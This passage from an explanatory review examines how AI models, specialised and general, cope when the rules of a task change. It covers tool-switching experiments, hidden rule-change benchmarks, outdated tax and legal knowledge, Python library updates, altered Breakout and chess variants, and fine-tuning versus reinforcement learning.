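| 5% of locks change, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% of locks change, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% of locks change, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Reinforcement learning moved the models towards the better choice in every row, whether that was the key or the hammer. One might have expected it to make them stick with the key more, since the key wins most games.

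Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also varied how often the models had seen each rule. The models responded less to failures of a rule they had seen in 900 games than to failures of one they had seen in many more. So the old rule's reliability delayed switching here, and extra practice with it did no harm. This counts against the simplest theory of habit, in which every use of a routine makes it harder to drop, and agrees with the finding that the strongest chess players were best at resisting a familiar move.

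Practice did harm the models when it almost never included a switch. In some sets of games, the player switched after two failures at most once in 232 decisions. None of the 90 models that started from these games learned to switch, and reinforcement learning made switching rarer. Reinforcement learning can only reward actions that a model tries, and these models almost always tried the key again. With four to eight times as much reinforcement learning, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch.

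A preliminary test of OLMo-3-7B, a model with ordinary training on human text, gave similar results. After one failure, the model's final version switched tools 95% of the time when it had a weak prior for the usual tool and 74% of the time when it had a strong one. Nobody knows how reliable its training data made each tool seem, so it is impossible to say which rate is closer to ideal.

### When an anomaly is worth a new theory

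With the key, the agent has only two options and knows both. It is harder to decide whether to consider a kind of rule one has so far ignored. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in systems that learn from examples in their context without changing their weights.

In their task, each of 16 positions in a row has a label of 0 or 1. The familiar kind of rule is a threshold, such as "every position from 4 upwards is 1", and 8% of the labels are flipped at random. In one example, a threshold at 4 fits everything except position 15, which has come up as 0 twice. Both 0s could be random flips, position 15 could be an exception to the threshold, or the true rule could be an interval, with 1s only from 4 to 14. An ideal Bayesian learner gives the interval a probability of 71% and the exception 21%.

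The learner can ignore the anomaly, note position 15 as an exception, wait, or pay a price to start considering intervals. Paying is better than never doing so if

H × (p × G − (1 − p) × L) > c

where H is the number of rounds left, p the probability that the richer kind of rule is needed, G the gain per round if it is, L the loss per round if it isn't, and c the price. Suppose p is 0.7, G is 0.5, L is 0.1 and c is 4. The expected gain is 0.32 a round, which comes to 9.6 over 30 rounds but only 3.2 over ten. The same evidence justifies a new theory in the longer game but not in the shorter one.

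Whether to wait also depends on the next question. Waiting for the answer can help if the question will be about position 16, where the interval and the quirk predict different labels, but it would teach the learner nothing if the question will be about position 2, where all the explanations agree. Li and colleagues found that, except at the lowest prices, an ideal learner thinks the richer rule is more likely than not long before adopting it is worth the price. By the same reasoning, a tax adviser who retires next month may sensibly adjust old habits instead of relearning the tax code.

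Small models that Li and colleagues trained on this task came close to the ideal decisions. Existing language models with 7 or 8 billion weights did much worse. In 53% to 65% of the cases where the ideal learner would pay, the anomalies had shifted these models' predictions of the next labels towards the interval rule, yet ten of the 13 versions tested never chose to pay. The predictions also shifted in the wrong places, as if the threshold had moved.

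When the prompt stated the gain per round, most models' choices changed with that number but not with the price or the number of rounds left. Three models that could reason at length gave all three factors about the right weight. But when they had to estimate the gain from the history, only one of them finished its reasoning, and it failed to estimate the gain. All of these models are small, so larger ones might well do better.

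### A hidden rule that changes halfway

In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight language models could detect a rule change and relearn the task, using 256 invented jobs in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In one job, the agent plans factory production. For each order, it sees eight measurements, such as the hours of labour remaining and the trend in the production line's output. It then chooses one of four actions, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order elsewhere. Only three of the measurements affect which action is best, and the agent doesn't know which three, or whether a high value calls for stronger or weaker action.

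Each job has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 cases, called probes, and see how well every action would do on each. It also sees how well its real choices did, but the details of past cases disappear from its context, so probes are its main source of evidence.

After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One measurement stops mattering, another replaces it, and one of the remaining two reverses its effect. For the factory planner, the best response to falling output is stronger action before the change and weaker action after it. The form of the rule stays the same. For example, if the best action depended on a weighted sum of three measurements, it still does.

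Wang and colleagues scored the choices by calibrated accuracy, which gives partial credit for near misses and corrects for chance. Each choice earns between 0, for the worst of the four actions, and 1, for the best. If the agent's average is p and random choices would average b, then

calibrated accuracy = (p − b) / (1 − b)

An agent that averaged 0.7 where random choices averaged 0.4 would score 50%. To measure how much the rule change lowered performance, Wang and colleagues also ran seven of the models with a rule that never changed.

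| Model | Rule never changes | Rule changes | Absolute loss (points) | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Not tested | 67.3% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62.5% | 61.9% | 0.6 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 67.6% | 52.9% | 14.7 | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.6% | 37.7% | 12.8 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41.1% | 35.1% | 6.0 | 15% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 22.8% | 20.6% | 2.2 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.4% | 12.3% | 0.1 | 1% |
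| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.7% | 8.1% | 0.6 | 7% |

Without the change, the seven models scored 5.3 points higher on average. Wang and colleagues' headline figure of 6.2 covers only six of them. These averages understate the initial drop, because about half of each job comes before the change. In the first batch after it, the six models that had learned something lost 26.9 points on average. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

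Models of middling strength lost the most. The two weakest models had barely learned the old rule, so their small losses are a floor effect. A mid-strength model can learn the old rule but may not notice that it no longer works, or may not manage to replace it. A very strong model should be able to notice the change and replace the rule. In the chess results, losses also peaked in the middle, among players who could only just find the better move.

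But only GPT-6 Sol's result suggests that losses shrink again among the most skilled models. Without it, losses mostly grow with skill. Gemini-3.8-Flash might have settled the question, but it had no run with an unchanging rule for comparison. Better detection doesn't explain why GPT-6 Sol lost so little, since it scored 48% when Wang and colleagues asked the models what had changed, hardly better than DeepSeek's 45%. Its loss may have been small because its score under the unchanging rule was unusually low. It used only 57 probes per job there, compared with 99 when the rule changed, so it may have stopped looking for improvements too soon.

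DeepSeek was also 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Sol under the steady rule but 9 points behind when the rule changed. This is only one pair out of many, though, and neither model is a novice.

### Repeating an old test

All eight models were better at noticing that a measurement had been replaced than that one had reversed. They identified 34% of the replacements' parts and 11% of the reversals. The scoring explains some of this gap, because a model got credit for a reversal only if it had the direction right both before and after the change. Still, negative transfer would be expected with a reversal. The measurement matters as much as before, so nothing prompts the agent to re-examine it, much as Churchill still had good reason to look for cars on Fifth Avenue.

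GPT-6 Sol made this mistake as the factory planner. It correctly replaced one measurement, but it still took falling output as a reason for stronger action, even though its own probes showed that rising output now required it. On an order where output was falling sharply, it chose the strongest of the four actions, which was the worst choice.

The surest way to detect a rule change in this test is to repeat an old probe. The answers don't vary by chance, so a different answer to the same probe means the rule has changed. Models that repeated more probes in a given job tended to describe the change better. But GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one probe per job on average, and in 66% of its jobs it gave exactly the same account of the rule before and after the change.

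Forcing the models to probe before every batch did not improve the average score, so too little probing is unlikely to be the main problem. Leaving past cases visible added 10.3 points on average, but Qwen3.8-27B did worse. It almost stopped repeating old probes and may have relied on evidence that the rule change had made obsolete.

An agent can also protect itself by never relying on a single method. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents several groups of tools that did the same job, then silently changed which group was reliable. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns. Less capable models often left out the reliable group, while the leading ones kept using it alongside the others. Using several groups takes extra work, but it lets an agent benefit from the right tool without first detecting the change.

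Surface changes can also slow agents down. Half of the games in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) change the characters, objects or layouts between rounds but keep the hidden rules the same, and agents can learn more slowly in these games. If a test changes the surroundings along with the rules, the new surroundings may therefore explain part of an agent's slower start after a deep rule change.

None of this tests long-trained expertise. In AdaExploreBench, an agent learns the old rule over five to seven batches and keeps it only in its context. The agent is therefore more like a student in the task-change experiments than like a bridge expert, whose habits are closer to the knowledge in a model's weights.

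*EvoBelief* (2026) comes closer to this, because its agent starts with expectations from its training. The agent uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to move through simple grid worlds with keys and doors. When it relied on those expectations, it was competent in worlds that mostly matched them but almost always failed where one hidden rule contradicted them. In one comparison, testing possible rules as it went raised its success rate from less than 1% to 79%. The model had no special training for these worlds, so the result is more about general expectations than expertise.

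### Laws that changed after training

A model's training data ends on a cutoff date, so its weights still reflect the law as it stood before then. A client's question may not hint that the law has changed since. A tax adviser who has missed an amendment is in much the same position.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested language models on 115 questions about German laws that had changed after the models' cutoff, including income tax law. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email. Before 2025 the objection needed a handwritten signature, but now an email is enough. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of the questions and fully applied the right version of the law on 14%. It never declined to answer. When a search system supplied the version in force on the relevant date, the model reached the right conclusion 83% of the time.

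Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so pure guessing might have beaten the model's 40%. That would be a reversal, with outdated knowledge worse than none. But the choice of questions made a reversal likely, because Prior and colleagues kept only those that the old and new laws answer differently. A lawyer who applied the old law perfectly would score zero. The test measures how much harm outdated knowledge does where an amendment matters, but it doesn't measure how often amendments matter in ordinary legal work.

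Models can get a changed law wrong without repeating the old version. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked models for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law on particular dates. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46.7% of 880 questions right. Only 6.5% of its answers were values from an earlier version of the rule, while 41% were figures that appeared nowhere in the rule's recorded history, so most of its errors came from not knowing the number.

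In a second run with other models, Nicolaysen found that outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for values that had changed after a model's cutoff. But those rules also had more past values, so a random wrong number was more likely to match one. When Nicolaysen counted an answer as outdated only if it matched the most recent different value, the gap shrank to 3.9 points (95% confidence interval −3.6 to 12.7). Nicolaysen therefore does not consider the effect robust.

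A model can be out of date without repeating an old rule. The US Congress raised the 2025 standard deduction, the amount a taxpayer can subtract from income without listing expenses, to $15,750 for a single person. According to *L-MARS* (2025), a model put the figure at $15,350. When asked to reason step by step, it added an estimate for inflation to the 2024 figure of $14,600 and got the same wrong answer. The method was sensible, but it assumed that Congress would not change the law.

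Knowing a newer rule can also make it harder to apply an older one. French company tax was 33⅓% in 2018 and is now 25%, and a court case about 2018 needs the old rate. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, tested eleven models on 209 questions about French tax law on given dates. The models averaged 3.0% from memory and 98.3% with a search system that picked the right version. Cymbler and colleagues had kept only questions that every model had got wrong in earlier trials, so the 3.0% is a poor measure of how often models fail. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that models can use the right version once they have it.

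### Software that still runs

Programmers rely on libraries, collections of ready-made functions that change from one release to the next. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 updates to Python libraries, released after the training cutoff of most of the models they tested, and described each update in the prompt. When the prompt gave only a brief notice of the change, the models at least partly adopted the update 75% of the time, and 43% of the code that adopted it ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. Asking models to check their work also helped.

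The models were old and fairly weak by late 2026. Habit explains only some of their failures. Of the cases in which a model did not adopt the update, 16% involved the old function, while 42% left out the required function. More than a third of the updates added something new, so there was no old version to unlearn.

Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) found in *LibEvoBench* that even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on library functions that had changed between releases than on functions that had stayed the same. Stating the release in the prompt made no measurable difference, but providing relevant documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The models' cutoff dates did not explain the gap, so part of the cause may be that models train on many releases without learning to tell them apart.

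Cipollone and colleagues tested the models without tools. A working agent could look up the documentation, but only if it recognises that it needs to. When an old function has been removed, the program crashes and the agent has a reason to check. Often, though, the old function still runs in the new release, so the agent gets no warning. Luchins's participants had the same problem when their long method kept giving the right amount of water.

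## Whether specialised training makes AI systems fall further

Most of the models in the last two sections were general models, trained on many subjects. If the bridge experiment is a guide, a specialised model that has learned from millions of games under one set of rules should lose more than a general model when those rules change. An expert's skill depends on the existing structure of a task, and further training under the same rules deepens that dependence. In the most pessimistic version of this argument, specialised AI has competence cliffs, where a small change to the task causes a large fall in performance.

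"Lose more" can mean several things. Suppose a specialised model scores 90 on a test, a general model scores 60, and guessing scores zero. The rules then change, and the general model drops to 48, a loss of 12 points, or 20% of its original score. The table shows how far the specialised model would have to fall to "lose more" in each sense.

| Prediction | Specialised model after the change |
|---|---|
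| Greater absolute loss | Scores below 78 |
| Greater proportional loss | Scores below 72 |
| Reversal | Scores below 48 |
| Slow recovery | Needs more practice under the new rules than the general model to regain its old level |

If the specialised model fell to 75, it would have lost more points than the general model but a smaller share of its score. If it fell to 60, it would have lost a larger share too, but it would still be the better model to use. The bridge experts lost more than the novices, stayed ahead and later recovered, so their results support only the prediction in the top row. The prediction that specialised AI will fall below general AI needs evidence from AI systems.

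### Breakout with the paddle moved

Some of the earliest evidence comes from video games such as Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained two systems on the ordinary game. An agent called A3C learned by trial and error which action to take on each screen. Their own system learned rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball meets a brick, and used them to plan. Both then played altered versions without further training.

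| Version of Breakout | A3C | A3C with objects labelled | Planning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not reported | Not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear in random places | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to keep up, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Raising the paddle is close to a surface change, because getting under the ball still works. Human experts usually cope well with such changes. A3C's trouble therefore looks unlike the bridge experts' and more like that of the physics novices who sorted problems by appearance.

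Kansky and colleagues do not report A3C's score on ordinary Breakout, so nobody can calculate how much it lost. They also tested an agent designed to carry learning from one task to the next. After training on 100,000 frames of the ordinary game, it needed a lot more training to cope with the wall in the middle. They did not compare it with an agent that started from scratch on the new version, so it is unclear whether the earlier training slowed it down or simply helped very little.

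Changing a game can also make it harder, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses changes that simplify the game. In its version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still. In its version of Pong, a kind of table tennis, the opponent's paddle stops moving after it returns the ball. This should make the game easier for the agent, but it also removes a cue. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, and agents learn to use it as a sign of where the ball is.

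Across 17 games and about 30 altered versions, every type of agent did worse after the changes, but the size of the fall varied a lot. One type that worked with a list of objects instead of raw pixels lost about 20%, and another, IMPALA, still scored above human experts on average.

Blüml and colleagues also had 128 people practise one game each for 10 to 15 minutes, play it for another 15 and then play an altered version. People coped much better than the agents, which had each trained on 200 million frames, or more than 900 hours of play. But the people had seen roads and bouncing balls all their lives and, unlike the agents, could keep learning during the test, so the result doesn't show that beginners adapt better than specialists. A fairer test would have compared each agent with a version of itself that had trained much less.

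### A chess model meets Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a specialised model with 270 million weights on about half a billion chess positions. Each position was paired with the best move according to Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It takes a position as input and outputs a move without calculating ahead.

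Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed every position with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, for example three queens. These positions can arise when a pawn reaches the far side of the board. When they tested the model on such positions, 97% of its moves were legal. Move quality fell more, with the model choosing Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, against 56% on ordinary positions, although the unusual positions came from later in the game and may have differed in difficulty. On puzzles with a single good answer, unusual pieces made little difference (68% against 71%).

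A larger change came from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the pieces on each player's back row. The pieces move as usual, but memorised openings are of little use. The model played 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish in both forms of chess. Ratings in each tournament average zero, so only the gaps between players matter.

| Player | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
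|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, level 3 | 114 | 169 |
| Stockfish, level 2 | −27 | 14 |
| Stockfish, level 1 | −126 | −86 |
| Chess transformer | 88 | −110 |

The transformer went from 115 points above level 2 to 124 points below it. This is a reversal, but level 2 is a weakened engine. It calculates, which makes it a different kind of specialist rather than a novice or a generalist.

The model seemed to lose nothing against the mixture of people and programs on the website Lichess, where its rating was 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. Human players also rely on memorised openings, so the shuffle probably hurt them about as much as it hurt the model. The same skill can therefore look fragile or robust depending on the opponents. The two ratings are only roughly comparable, however, because they come from different groups of opponents, whom Mészáros and colleagues could not choose.

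In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The transformer still made legal moves 96% of the time, but it finished last and won only 107 of its 500 games. Its play seems to have worsened gradually as the game moved further from its training.

### Why search adapts and learned moves do not

A program that searches keeps the rules of a game separate from its choice of move. In one simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With six stones left, the right move is to take two. The opponent must then leave one, two or three stones, and the first player can take them all. If the rule changes so that whoever takes the last stone loses, taking two becomes a mistake, because the opponent can take three of the remaining four and leave the last stone behind. The right move is then to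 take one.

A search program tries out the possible sequences of moves and checks who wins at the end of each. If the winning rule changes, a programmer only has to edit the line that names the winner, and the next search finds the right move. A program that has learned its moves from millions of ordinary games has stored something closer to "with six stones, take two". It has no separate rule about the last stone that a programmer could edit. The chess transformer also can't be told about a new rule in words, because its only input is the position.

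Chess is too large to search to the end, so an engine stops partway and estimates who is ahead, and programmers have tuned those estimates for ordinary chess. Stockfish cannot play Horde, because it tries to checkmate the opposing king and White has no king in that variant. Mészáros and colleagues had to use a version that other programmers had adapted to chess variants. If a rule changes without announcement, search cannot help until somebody notices the change and programs the new rule.

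### Specialists and generalists on strange boards

Chess-playing language models allow a more direct comparison, though only under the ordinary rules. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) compared general language models with Leela Chess Zero, a specialised program that learned by playing against itself and also searches through possible moves. They used 500 common positions, 500 reached by random moves and 500 with pieces scattered over the board.

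At their lowest reasoning settings, the general models often made illegal moves on scattered positions. Illegal moves made up 0.2% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers on common positions and 52% on scattered ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2% and 72%, but Pleiss and colleagues also counted answers they could not read as moves, which were common for Claude. Leela made no illegal moves.

Pleiss and colleagues measured the quality of play by estimating how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. GPT-5, with moderate reasoning, lost 12 per move on common positions and 299 on scattered ones. Leela's average loss ranged from 4 on one kind of position to 54 on another. Leela, the specialist, played much better throughout, and its losses also increased less, in both absolute and relative terms.

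This is the opposite of what the argument from human experts predicts, but it does not refute the argument, because scattering the pieces does not change the rules. Kilov suggested that experts in some fields may handle unusual cases well but still fail when a rule changes. Leela's search would also help it with an unfamiliar board, whatever its network had learned.

In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) found that a very narrow specialist can also beat broader ones in the field they share. A model with 25 million weights, trained only on chess positions and their best moves, chose the right move in 85% of positions from checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, a general model with 3 billion weights and extra training on chess, did so in 28%. A version of the small model trained only on positions from complete games chose the right move in 2% and made legal moves 28% of the time. Tang attributes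 this poor result to the kind of positions that version had seen. It had also seen far fewer positions, about 55,000 against more than 13 million for the successful version, so quantity may explain much of the gap.

Tang then let models try up to ten times, with a chess engine rejecting bad moves and listing the legal ones. A general model without chess training went from 1% to 21%. ChessGPT reached only 34% with this feedback but 59% with ten separate tries and no feedback. Perhaps narrow training leaves a model less able to use correction, which would matter a lot after a rule change. However, Tang did not change any rules, and the engine did much of the task for the general model.

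### Fine-tuning can push a model below its starting point

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a fair test of reversal. Chu and colleagues took copies of one partly trained model and trained them further under a single rule. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and others by reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for correct results. The researchers then changed the rule and stated the new one in the prompt.

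One task was a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With two queens, a four and an ace (worth one), the old solution is 10 + 10 + 4 × 1. Under the new values this comes to 28, so the player needs a different solution, such as 12 × (4 − 1) − 12. The other task was navigating a city. The model had learned to give compass directions, but in the test it had to say "left" or "right".

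| Accuracy under the changed rule | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored lower than its less specialised version on every task. The models in all three columns started from the same weights, so model size cannot explain the gap. The navigation score of 1.3% calls for a little caution, because picking permitted directions at random would probably score higher. The fine-tuned model may have kept giving answers in the old form, and it may have been able to work out the route but not to express it in the new terms.

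The same table shows that more training in one domain doesn't necessarily make a model more rigid. Reinforcement learning on the same old rule improved performance under the new one. This may be partly because the models could revise their answers after a checker identified their errors. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the altered card game by six points when the model had ten checks per problem, but by only about half a point when it had one.

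Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, measured accuracy on the card game throughout supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy under the old card values kept rising. Under the new values it rose at first and then fell, from 17.5% to 9.0% in a Llama model and from 19.7% to 17.1% in a Qwen model. The percentages are consistent with a test of 234 problems. If that was its size, the Qwen model went from 46 right answers to 40, which could be chance. The Llama model's fall from 41 to 21 is harder to attribute to chance. It suggests that a little specialisation helped with the new rule but further training hurt, much as Crooks and McNeil's students failed the last water-jug problem mainly after long practice.

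Later reinforcement learning brought the Llama model back to 15.4%, but it could not repair models that had been fine-tuned for too long. Chu and colleagues found the same limit. The models got more practice under the old rules, not the new ones, so these results are not evidence about recovery.

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model too. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on stories about who believes what. A first-order question asks where Anne thinks the ball is. A fourth-order question asks what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth believes. Training on fourth-order questions alone raised accuracy on them from 34% to 86% but cut accuracy on first-order questions from 66% to 35%. A model trained on all four orders scored 94% on fourth-order questions and 63% on first-order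 ones. The rules of the task didn't change, so this is evidence only of lost generality, but it shows that training on a mixture of cases can prevent most of that loss.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

How far a model falls may also depend on what its training rewards. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models rewarded for a correct final answer with models rewarded for correct steps. They tested the models on competition mathematics with altered rules, such as adding before multiplying.

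| Model and reward | Ordinary rules | Altered rules | Absolute loss | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% | 29.9 points | 44% |
| Qwen 3B, steps | 69.9% | 58.7% | 11.2 points | 16% |
| Qwen 7B, final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% | 35.6 points | 45% |
| Qwen 7B, steps | 81.1% | 73.4% | 7.7 points | 10% |
| Llama 8B, final answer | 46.4% | 22.0% | 24.4 points | 53% |
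| Llama 8B, steps | 47.8% | 36.8% | 11.0 points | 23% |

For each model, the two kinds of reward led to nearly the same score under the ordinary rules but very different scores under the altered ones. So scores under the ordinary rules don't show which of two equally skilled specialists will cope better with a change.

Chen and colleagues explain the gap by what they call a shortcut. If multiplication comes first in every training problem, a model that ignores any statement of the rule and a model that reads it will reach the same final answers and earn the same rewards. The shortcut is easier to learn, so training favours it. For a model that relies entirely on the shortcut, they derive a lower limit on the error in new conditions:

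error ≥ (1 − η) × δ

Here η is the share of new cases in which the shortcut still works, and δ is the lowest error rate the model can have on the rest. If the shortcut works in 60% of cases and the model fails at least 90% of the time on the others, the overall error rate is at least 36%. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, so a million more problems under the old rule would not help unless the shortcut failed on some of them.

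Neither the formula nor the table shows that rewarding final answers makes models more rigid. The formula describes a model that has already learned the shortcut, and the table has no row for the models before either kind of training. Rewarding final answers may have increased rigidity, or it may have had no effect while rewarding steps reduced it. Chen and colleagues also give few details of what their step reward checked. If it checked steps in problems with altered rules, the models trained with it had practised dealing with rule changes. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, rewarding correct results was associated with better performance under a changed rule.

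Chen and colleagues dropped 28 of the 500 problems as unsolvable. Their four scores for the Qwen models rewarded for final answers match those in the 2025 paper *Rethinking RL Evaluation* if the same number of right answers is divided by 472 instead of 500. For example, 64.2% of 500 is 321, and 321 out of 472 is 68.0%. The match would make sense if the models had failed all 28 dropped problems even in their original form, which seems unlikely. The large falls under final-answer reward are therefore not an independent repeat of the earlier result, and the ordinary scores may be slightly too high.

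### Training on pairs that differ in one condition

If training under one unchanging rule teaches a model to ignore the rule, training under varied rules should teach it to notice which rule applies. Dane similarly proposed that a changing environment keeps human experts flexible.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, tested something close to this with a small model that picks an action from a menu. They trained it on pairs of cases that were identical except for one condition. In one pair, the policy is to release a payment unless the request is past the deadline. Only one of the two requests is past the deadline, so the right action changes between them.

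Rajput and colleagues counted how often the model got both halves of a pair right. This is stricter than ordinary accuracy, because a model that always released the payment would be right half the time but never get a whole pair right. On 150 new pairs, the share with both answers correct rose from 30% to 98.7% after further training. A copy that had the same amount of further training on unrelated material got 29% of pairs right.

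However, the policy stays the same within each pair, and only the facts of the case change. A model could therefore learn "past the deadline, so refuse" without ever reading the policy. Rajput and colleagues point out that the decisive test would keep the facts fixed and change only the rule, but they had not yet run it. On 36 short questions with rules that people had written for real use, the model got half right both before and after the special training. Varied training is a promising remedy for rule changes, but this experiment does not show that it works.

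### Where the analogy with human experts fails

The analogy holds up best on what uniform practice leaves out. A model trained only on queens worth 10 has never had to check what a queen is worth, just as Churchill had never had to question his habit of looking left. The model can then apply the old rule even though the new one is available.

AI systems recover differently from the bridge experts, who improved by continuing to play. A deployed model can usually adapt only within its context, as the agents in AdaExploreBench partly did, and it does not keep those gains. Its developers, however, can retrain it on a mixture of old and new rules, or return to a copy saved before the specialised training began. How fast a specialised model recovers may therefore depend as much on what its developers do as on how ingrained its habits are.

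AI also has no natural equivalent of a human novice. A small language model doesn't qualify because it is weaker at almost everything, whereas a human novice at bridge lacks only practice at bridge. An untrained network would score at chance both before and after the rules change. The closest equivalent is an earlier copy of the specialist model, which is why Chu and colleagues' starting model is so useful.

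People keep their ability to follow instructions when they become experts. Learning bridge does not make anyone worse at understanding the sentence "the lowest card now leads". But fine-tuning changes the same weights that a model uses to understand its prompt. A fine-tuned model might therefore fail under a new rule because it has a strong habit, or because it has become worse at understanding instructions in general. These problems would need different remedies.

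Finally, the argument applies only if the specialist starts ahead. Leela does, but a small model fine-tuned for tax questions may answer them worse than a large general model even under the old law. If the large model is also better after the law changes, the change has not reversed their ranking.

### The comparison nobody has made

To separate these possibilities, a researcher could train three copies of one general model. The first would train for a long time in a single domain under one set of rules. The second would train for the same amount of time across many domains, and the third would train in the single domain under varied rules. All three would take the same test under the old rules and then under new ones, with the new rule stated in the prompt. A version of the task in invented symbols would show how much of any fall in scores came from difficulty alone.

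Comparing the scores before and after the change would answer the questions about absolute loss, proportional loss and reversal, at least for that model and domain. To measure recovery, the researcher would then train every copy on the same number of examples of the new rules, and add a copy of the original model that had never practised the old ones. If the specialist needed more examples than that copy to learn the new rules, the old training would have slowed it down. The experiments with Breakout agents and card-playing models could not show this. Repeating the experiment with larger and smaller rule changes would show whether performance falls gradually or suddenly as the changes get larger.

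Chu and colleagues' card game already provides much of the equipment: a shared starting model, a rule that can be changed in one sentence, and answers that a computer can check. It still needs the copies with broader and more varied training, and practice with queens worth 12.
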